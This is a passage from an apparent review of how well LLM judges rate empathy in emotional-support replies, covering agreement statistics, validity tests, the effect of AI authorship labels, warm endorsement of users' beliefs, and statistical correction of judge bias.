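Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated too generously. Recipients mostly used the top three points of the seven-point scale, perhaps because it felt rude to criticise someone who had tried to help. Crowdworkers also gave high scores. If both groups score generously, they will agree to some extent even if they notice different things.

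Weighted kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, because it falls when one rater is stricter than the other. If recipients give three replies 5, 6 and 7 and an expert gives them 3, 4 and 5, kappa is only 0.25, even though both rank the replies in the same order. The preprint doesn't report a rank correlation for each group, which would show whether experts misjudged which replies helped or were merely harsher about all of them.

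A later experiment suggests that lay people and experts value some of the same things. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably saw replies that met the normative criteria for empathic communication as more expressive of empathy. However, recognising the better reply is easier than rating a single reply on a seven-point scale, and these participants were still judging how much empathy a reply expressed. How well a judge matches experts or lay people also does not determine which group it should match.

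### Ranking systems and scoring replies

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) used a far larger benchmark, MentalAlign-70k, which covers 1,000 one-turn mental health conversations. Each conversation has ten replies, one from the original dataset and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, giving 70,000 scores from each judge.

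Badawi and colleagues classify four attributes as cognitive (guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety) and three as affective (empathy, helpfulness and understanding). They define helpfulness as reducing distress, and understanding as accurately reflecting the person's emotional experience.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares real differences between the rated items with disagreement between raters. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between raters, while the absolute version counts it as disagreement. For the judge that scored every reply one point too high, the consistency version is 1 and the absolute version is 0.77.

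Both versions in this study compare average scores for nine language models. Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes nearly all the noise in single scores, so the results show how well a judge ranks systems. Badawi and colleagues don't report how well it scores individual replies, but their error figures make it possible to work this out. The mean squared error between judge and experts equals

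b² + s² + t² − 2rst

where b is the judge's average offset, s and t are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and r is the correlation between them. For Claude on empathy, the error is 1.181, b is 0.641, s is 0.979 and t is 0.720, so r is about 0.50. The last column below gives the same calculation for every attribute. Each range covers the four judges.

| Attribute | Systems, consistency | Systems, absolute agreement | Single replies, implied correlation |
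|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance (cognitive) | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.53 to 0.61 |
| Informativeness (cognitive) | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.62 |
| Relevance (cognitive) | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Safety (cognitive) | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.52 |
| Empathy (affective) | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Helpfulness (affective) | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
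| Understanding (affective) | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | 0.33 to 0.46 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges are reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on affective attributes and unreliable on safety and relevance. For empathy, all four judges ranked the systems much as the experts did but scored them 0.58 to 0.82 points higher. Even the agreement on ranking is uncertain because only nine systems were compared, and the 95% interval for Claude's consistency on empathy runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

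Subtracting the offset may not be enough, because GPT-4o's average empathy score was 4.78 out of 5, close to the ceiling that hid differences in *EmplifAI*.

The division into cognitive and affective attributes explains the pattern poorly. The judges were worst at ranking systems on two of the four cognitive attributes, and on single replies they did only slightly worse on empathy than on guidance. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance need expertise that the models lack. Another explanation is that nearly every system did well on them. The experts' average safety scores ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, whereas guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51. After removing the offsets, all four judges disagreed with the experts less about safety than about guidance. The statistic is low for safety mainly because the systems differed little.

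The reply-level results for relevance and understanding are more worrying because these attributes are closest to appropriateness and to recognising an emotion. The correlations are between 0.33 and 0.46, which is too weak to trust a judge's verdict on a single reply. GPT-4o reached 0.73 on *SD-Eval*, where the judge had the emotion label and the replies differed more in quality.

The paper does not report how closely the three experts agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from errors by the judges. Its estimate of 80 to 170 hours for all the human rating, at five to ten minutes per conversation, suggests that only one expert read each conversation. If two experts' empathy ratings would also have correlated at about 0.5, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as another expert would have.

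### When models agree with each other and not with people

Hasan and colleagues compared models' ratings with people's ratings of their own emotions. The people had read news stories about harm to others, written short essays about their reactions, and rated how strongly they felt six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness. Llama 3 and GPT-4 then rated the same emotions from the essays alone.

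| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Llama with itself, on a second run | 0.99 |
| Llama with GPT-4 | 0.80 |
| Llama with the writers | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 with the writers | 0.19 |

Hasan and colleagues argue that the human scores, which they call crowdsourced labels, contain many errors. Some scores are surely wrong. For example, one person wrote that their heart broke for the children killed in a war but gave themselves a 1, the lowest possible score, probably by clicking carelessly. The models gave about 6.

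Another person summarised a mining disaster in flat, factual sentences and gave themselves a 7, while both models scored the text below 2. Carelessness may explain this gap too, but someone can be deeply moved and still write plainly. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues report what they call a silent empathy effect, in which people feel empathy but fail to express it. The writers' scores measure the empathy they felt and the models' scores measure the empathy expressed in the text, so the two could differ without either being wrong.

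Hasan and colleagues had three people choose between the writer's score and the model's for 20 essays, without knowing which was which. The majority chose the model's score for 18. But these were the 20 essays where the two scores differed most, and careless answers are most likely among them. The three people were also co-authors, and they were asked to choose the score that best reflected the empathy expressed in the essay, which is what the model had rated. The result supports using models to catch gross errors in such data, but it doesn't show that the model's score is better for a typical essay.

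The alpha of 0.80 between two models doesn't establish that their judgments are right, because models can share mistakes. Models can also agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two model judges and four people ranked models as emotional companions. Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.971 among the judges and 0.579 among the people. The rank correlation between judges and people was 0.545, which could easily be due to chance because the comparison covered only six models.

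*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested clearer rubrics with five judges on news summaries, health answers and dialogue. The clearer wording increased the judges' agreement with one another but not their agreement with people. A precise rubric can lead every judge to the same interpretation, but people may interpret it differently.

Judges also agree with one another mainly when they can base their ratings on specific wording. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three judges rated the severity of risks in medical answers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71 for how an answer expressed a dose, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medicines, which both require clinical judgement. Low agreement between judges is therefore an easily checked sign that their ratings may be unreliable, although high agreement does not guarantee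 that the ratings are correct.

### Tests from the second half of 2026

Most of the judges in the two large empathy studies date from 2024 and 2025. Benchmarks published since then report higher agreement, largely on narrower questions. *DistressBench* uses a panel of three judges, each giving a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. On 75 tasks, the panel's majority verdict agreed with individual clinicians (average kappa 0.73) more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). *DistressBench* warns against reading this as greater expertise, because a majority of three averages out noise that remains in a single clinician's verdict.

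*K-Bench* (2026), on high-risk mental health conversations, also reports that the judge matched the standard derived from clinicians' ratings more consistently than the clinicians agreed with one another. The same caution about consensus applies. The clinicians gave identical answers in 89.4% of comparisons, a figure that includes agreement by chance. They differed most when grading how severe a risk was.

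In *RESCUE-BENCH* (2026), which covers emotional support for couples and families, a judge gave exactly the same score as people in 79.5% of 200 cases. Half of those cases concerned emotion recognition. But the judge was comparing a model's prediction with an annotated answer, so the result supports using a judge to score recognition separately but is weaker evidence for using one to score the reply.

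Agreement is still weak on broader questions. *SPLIT* (2026) compared a jury of models with people on replies in English and Ukrainian. The jury's ratings correlated only weakly with people's for empathy, and not at all for how well replies fitted the cultural context.

The way researchers choose a judge can inflate these agreement figures. *DistressBench* selected its panel using the clinicians' labels on those same 75 tasks, and *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* picked its empathy judge from five candidates by agreement with human ratings. Choosing a judge this way is sensible, but its lead over the other candidates will usually be partly luck, so its agreement on a fresh sample is a more reliable figure.

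Adding more judges does not always improve agreement with experts. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with clinicians on 50 medical answers. All four accepted answers that the stricter clinician rejected. When an answer counted as appropriate if at least two judges accepted it, the panel's kappa with that clinician was 0.30. Requiring all four to accept raised it to 0.56, about the same as Grok alone (0.55). When judges share a lenient bias, the voting rule can matter more than the number of votes. The two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47 with each other, so a judge's apparent accuracy also depended on which clinician it was compared with.

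A single agreement figure can also hide where a judge fails. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a judge may correlate with people overall and still differ from them about which items are ambiguous or hard to rate. For empathy, it is therefore worth calculating agreement separately for messages that make the emotion plain and messages that leave it open. If a judge reached 0.8 on the first group and 0.2 on the second, overall agreement would still look good on a test set made up mostly of plain messages.

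## What an empathy score can and cannot support

A judge's agreement with raters is good evidence for some claims about empathy but hardly any for others. Even if the judge agreed closely with experts, ignored reply length and favoured no developer, an average score of 4.4 for a chatbot would not show that users feel understood or that the replies help them.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that early studies of model judges tested only one part of it, convergent validity, by correlating the judges' scores with human ratings. Convergent validity means that two measures of the same quality agree. A score also needs discriminant validity, which means that it doesn't track something else, such as fluency. If researchers use the score to predict an effect,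 such as a calmer user, it also needs predictive validity.

Human ratings can be a weak standard too, because raters often work from vague definitions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that tested judges on the same news summaries, and only one used the definition of fluency given to the original human raters.

| Claim | Evidence it needs beyond agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| The words show empathy | Scores that stay the same after irrelevant edits and change when an edit adds or removes understanding |
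| Recipients feel understood | Ratings from the people who received the replies and knew who or what wrote them |
| The replies help | Later measurements of distress or behaviour, with a comparison group |
| The model recognises emotions | A separate recognition test on messages that reveal the emotion |
| One system is better than another | The same messages and information for both, and a check of the judge's errors on each |

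### Does the score change when the quality does?

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges with small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others made a claim go further beyond its evidence, and human annotators confirmed the direction of the change. At comparable settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. A judge can therefore rarely change its verdict after style edits and still miss most changes in the quality it is supposed to measure.

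Agreement with human labels does not show that a judge considered the quality it was asked to score. On five public datasets, simple programs that used only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, so a judge could match many of them the same way.

The same test would work for empathy. If a reply to a lonely speaker says "The evenings must be quiet without him", changing it to "It must be quiet in the evenings without him" should not change the score. Changing it to "You'll get used to quiet evenings without him" should lower the score, because that reply dismisses the feeling. The edits need to be chosen carefully, because tone can matter a great deal to empathy even though it is irrelevant to a scientific claim. Chen and colleagues did not test empathy, so we don't know how well judges would do on this test.

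### Learning to write what the judge rewards

The 2026 Lend an Ear study is a good test of how much we can learn from scoring the words of a reply. Kumar and colleagues asked 968 people to comfort characters with troubles such as the loss of a job or a parent, all played by GPT-4o. Each participant had three conversations. Between conversations, some received feedback from a GPT-4o coach, some watched two short training videos, some did both, and a control group did neither.

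GPT-4o then scored the participants' messages for six behaviours. Encouraging the other person to say more, validating feelings and showing understanding added to the total, while unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings lowered it. The coach raised participants' totals by 2.9 points, or about one standard deviation. The videos raised them by 0.55 standard deviations, and the two together by 1.26.

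The coach and the judge were the same model and used the same framework, so participants may just have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. To check, Kumar and colleagues had 150 other people compare pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. The resulting ranking correlated with the judge's scores at 0.75, so the scores reflect something that ordinary readers value.

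The scores were much less informative when the two conversations scored close together. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% at five points and 93% at ten. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points. The paper estimates that an observer would prefer a conversation with that improvement about two-thirds of the time, but its statistical model implies about 58%.

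The study can't show that anyone felt heard, because a language model always played the person in distress. The scores are also a poor measure of what the writers felt, because of the silent empathy effect. The writers' answers to questionnaires about their own empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in scores.

### How a reply feels when it comes from an AI

Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that people feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from an AI, although the Lend an Ear experiment did not test this. The largest test is *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its nine studies, 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-generated replies, some labelled as human and some as AI. They rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and had more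 positive and fewer negative feelings after receiving them. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply also rated it lower.

*AI can help people feel heard* (2024) found that AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that recipients felt less heard once they realised an AI had written the message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which these two effects cancelled out, so that people felt equally heard by humans and by the AI when the messages were accurately labelled.

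Labelling advice as human or AI has a real but modest effect on empathy ratings in some settings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as human 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice labelled as AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* reports only limited evidence of a penalty for the AI label, in two experiments with 1,141 readers of relationship advice. In the first experiment, advice from GPT-4 averaged 4.18 out of 5 for cognitive empathy with a human label and 3.98 with an AI label. The difference, a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, is close to the medical result but was not statistically significant. These readers were also judging advice meant for someone else, and they may care less about its source than a person who needs comfort would.

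A judge that sees only the text gives "The evenings must be quiet without him" the same score whether a friend or an app wrote it. Hiding the author makes sense when the aim is to rate the words. But when users know they are talking to a chatbot, a score for unattributed text can overstate how understood they will feel.

Rubin and colleagues found that the label lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. It could therefore change how AI systems rank against each other, since a system that writes "I'm heartbroken for you" might lose more than one that asks a thoughtful question. If the label lowered every AI system's ratings by the same amount, it would affect only comparisons with people.

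Ratings are also a poor guide to whom people want to talk to. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign participants a human or an AI, but in real life people choose. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* concludes that people prefer human empathy even though they sometimes rate the AI's replies higher.

Feeling understood also differs from being helped. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which a 25-minute emotional conversation benefited people whether they believed their partner was human or an AI. To show that a system helps, researchers must measure its effect on users. A 2017 randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, for example, measured participants' symptoms of depression over two weeks.

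### Warm agreement with a harmful belief

A comforting reply can still make matters worse. Suppose the speaker in the flat writes, "My brother finally moved out. He obviously can't stand me." One reply is "I'm so sorry. It really hurts when your own brother can't stand you." Another is "I'm so sorry, that really hurts. Did he say why he was leaving?" Both acknowledge the pain, but the first treats a guess about the brother as fact. Giving the judge the gold emotion label "lonely" would not help it distinguish the two replies, because the label records what the speaker felt, not whether the speaker's belief is true.

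Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, developed a rubric that separates comfort from agreement. It has nine dimensions, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups:

| Group | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Soothe | Validates feelings, calms distress, affirms the person's worth |
| Reframe | Offers another interpretation, explains the reaction in psychological terms, gently questions the person's moral view |
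| Endorse | Agrees about who is to blame, agrees about causes and motives, intensifies the emotion |

For each dimension, the judge first decides whether the behaviour is present and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4. This separates errors in detecting a behaviour from errors in rating its strength. However, the wording has at least one flaw, because a dismissive reply can score 1 for emotional validation while a reply that never mentions feelings scores 0. A reply passes the validation test if it refers to the person's emotional state, and the example for level 1 is "You're probably overreacting a bit, it's not that big a deal."

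Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judges from other developers, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the version with no role, while the therapist did the opposite. The share of replies that agreed with the user's view of causes and motives was 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist.

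Across 8,930 replies, the correlation between Soothe and Endorse was 0.04. How comforting a reply is barely predicts whether it endorses the user's beliefs, so we shouldn't expect a judge that rewards comfort to detect endorsement.

Two annotators from a professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies, and members of the public scored them too. These are the weighted kappas:

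| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Public's average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen with Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The judges' figures for Endorse look better than the experts' agreement with each other, but here too the comparison with an average favours the judges, as Chi and colleagues point out. The experts' figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The sample deliberately included many replies with high and low Endorse scores, which tends to raise agreement. The judges probably detect endorsement, but a sample of 60 replies and two experts is too small to show how well.

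Both experts found a particular kind of endorsement in 30 cases, but a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of them (60%). The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, rating them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. A developer who chose between the two by user preference would have no reason to avoid the one that endorses more.

A developer who checks a judge only against lay ratings could have the same problem, because a judge that overlooks endorsement might still agree well with the raters. It would be safer to add a separate question to the judge's prompt, such as whether the reply states as fact something the speaker only supposes, and to check the judge's answers against those of experts.

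Endorsement isn't always harmful, since someone who really has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they were. Chi and colleagues measured only the replies, not their effects, so the study shows that ratings can miss a plausible cause of harm, but it doesn't show how often harm results.

### Does more empathy mean less accuracy?

A 2025 paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher argued that training language models to be warmer makes them less reliable and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* tests whether warmth itself causes these problems by training three small models on the same 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with replies rewritten to be warmer. If warmth is the cause, the models trained on the original replies should have been largely unaffected.

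| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warmer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek, factual recall | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, factual recall | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Llama, empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| DeepSeek, empathy (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

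Training on the original replies did at least as much damage in most of these cases. Much of the loss therefore came from the training data, which was general chat and had little in common with the tests. Without this control, the researchers could easily have blamed the loss on warmth.

Warmth still reduced accuracy in some conditions. When the researchers changed only the instructions, without any training, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in mathematics fell steadily from 0.915 to 0.846 as the instructions became warmer. With instructions to be warm only about emotional matters, it was 0.904. By contrast, when Llama was instructed to be warm throughout, its mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.65 while its medical reasoning score halved. The relationship between empathy and accuracy varies, so a high empathy score is not evidence that a reply's facts are right or wrong.

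The empathy judge could not have revealed factual errors, because its prompt includes the instruction "Do not confuse empathy with correctness, safety, or detail." This is a reasonable way to keep the qualities apart, but it means someone has to check the facts separately.

The researchers chose one of five candidate prompts, and its scores had a weighted kappa of 0.764 with people's ratings of existing counselling answers. They then used it to score answers that nobody had rated, from their newly trained models. They urge caution about these scores, partly because the study that produced the human ratings had found that model judges can overrate models' answers.

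In a separate check, people rated sets of replies to the same question. GPT-4o agreed with those ratings on which of two replies was more empathetic 78% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed 80% of the time. An older automatic measure of warmth agreed only 31% of the time, so sounding warm and being empathetic are evidently different enough that a measure of one can be a very poor measure of the other.

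### When several ratings are reasonable

So far, each comparison of model judges with people has treated one human rating, average or majority verdict as correct. A judge can therefore look right or wrong purely because of how researchers combined the ratings.

Suppose ten people rate the reply "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!" Five imagine a relieved speaker and give it a 5, and five imagine a lonely one and give it a 1. The average is 3, so a judge that answers 3 is scored as perfectly accurate, although no rater thought the reply was mediocre. Or suppose all ten think both "appropriate" and "inappropriate" are defensible but have to choose one, and seven choose "appropriate". A judge that answers "inappropriate" is marked wrong, even though every rater would accept its answer.

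In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three reasons why human ratings differ. People may interpret the item differently, make careless mistakes, or consider several answers reasonable and pick one. If people tend to pick one reasonable answer and an LLM judge tends to pick another, the two will seem to disagree even when they would accept exactly the same answers.

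The validation method can change which judge researchers choose. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, which, like empathy, is a quality on which reasonable people differ. The judge chosen with the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that allowed for several acceptable answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. On an empathy scale, a judge's score could then count as acceptable if enough raters had marked it. Raters who know the gold emotion label will probably accept fewer scores, so researchers should report whether raters saw the label.

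Defenders of model judges reply that a judge only has to do as well as another person would, because people don't match a single correct answer either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test that needs only a modest set of human ratings, and found that models can sometimes replace human raters.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the approach to studies in which different people rate different items. It repeatedly forms small panels of human ratings and replaces one person's rating with the model's. The test supports replacing a human rater with the model if agreement within the mixed panels is no worse than within the all-human ones, allowing for a small margin. About 100 items are often enough.

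This is a fair answer to the complaint that human ratings are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the raters are measuring the right thing. If lay raters overlook warm agreement with a harmful belief, a judge that also overlooks it could pass the test. The test is most useful when the raters are people whose judgement the claim depends on, such as clinicians for a claim about safety or recipients for a claim about feeling understood.

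### Correcting the average with human ratings

Another response is to accept that the judge is biased, measure the bias and subtract it. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this with prediction-powered inference, which combines many model scores with a small number of human ratings.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 replies and its average is 4.4. People rate a random 100 of the same replies. On those 100, the judge's average is 4.5 and the human average is 3.9, so the judge is 0.6 points too generous. The corrected average is

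4.4 − (4.5 − 3.9) = 3.8

In general, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the average human score can be estimated by taking the judge's average on the full set and subtracting the average gap (judge score minus human score) on the sample that people rated. If that sample is random, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. If researchers choose the strangest or worst replies for people to rate, the gap may not apply to the rest.

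It may seem odd that the answer is 3.8 when people gave an average of 3.9. The same sum written differently shows why:

3.9 + (4.4 − 4.5) = 3.8

The judge's scores suggest that the 100 replies were slightly better than the full set, so the correction lowers the human average by 0.1.

The uncertainty has two sources, because both the judge's average and the gap come from limited samples. If s is the standard deviation of the judge's scores, d is the standard deviation of the gaps on individual replies, N is the number of replies the judge scored and n is the number people rated, the standard error is approximately

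√(s²/N + d²/n)

Suppose s is 0.7 and d is 1.0. The standard error is then √(0.49/1,000 + 1/100), or about 0.10, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.6 to 4.0. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 human ratings. Having the judge score 10,000 replies instead of 1,000 would hardly change the interval, but collecting 400 human ratings would nearly halve its width.

A weak judge adds little precision to the human ratings. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.45 between judge and human on individual replies. The human ratings alone would give 3.9 plus or minus 0.22, while the correction gives 3.8 plus or minus 0.20. With a correlation of 0.9, the corrected margin would fall to about 0.12. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also finds that a corrected estimate can be more precise than human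 ratings alone if the judge is accurate enough.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) refines the method by weighting the judge's scores between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. In the invented example, a weight of 0 leaves the human average of 3.9, a weight of 1 gives 3.8, and the best weight, about 0.7, gives 3.83. The method still needs enough human ratings to estimate the gap. The paper sets a minimum of 15, which is far too few for a precise estimate here.

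The correction moves the judge's average score towards the average these particular raters would have given, so it also reflects anything they overlook. It does not improve the judge's ranking of individual replies.

Each system and label condition needs its own correction, because the judge's bias can differ between them. Suppose the 3.8 is for replies written without the emotion label, and that with the label the generator writes longer, warmer replies and the judge's average rises to 4.7. Subtracting the old gap of 0.6 gives 4.1, an apparent gain of 0.3. But if the judge overrates the warmer style by 0.9 points, the correct estimate is 3.8 and the label has made no difference to human ratings.

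*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a real case of this kind in a study of teams of AI agents. The judge was supposed to count false assertions, but it also counted statements in which an agent reported a teammate's mistake. The experimental treatment affected how often this happened, so the errors biased the comparison instead of just adding noise. Three capable judges reproduced the problem, so a better model would not have fixed it. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) estimates a separate correction for every combination of task, model and setup.

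Correcting each condition separately requires many human ratings. With 100 ratings in each of two conditions and the same standard deviations as before, the difference between the corrected averages has a margin of about 0.28 points, so a study could easily miss a real improvement of 0.2. With 400 ratings per condition, the margin falls to about 0.15. If researchers also run the judge with and without the emotion label, they can use the same human ratings for both versions of the judge, but they have to calculate the gap separately for each version.
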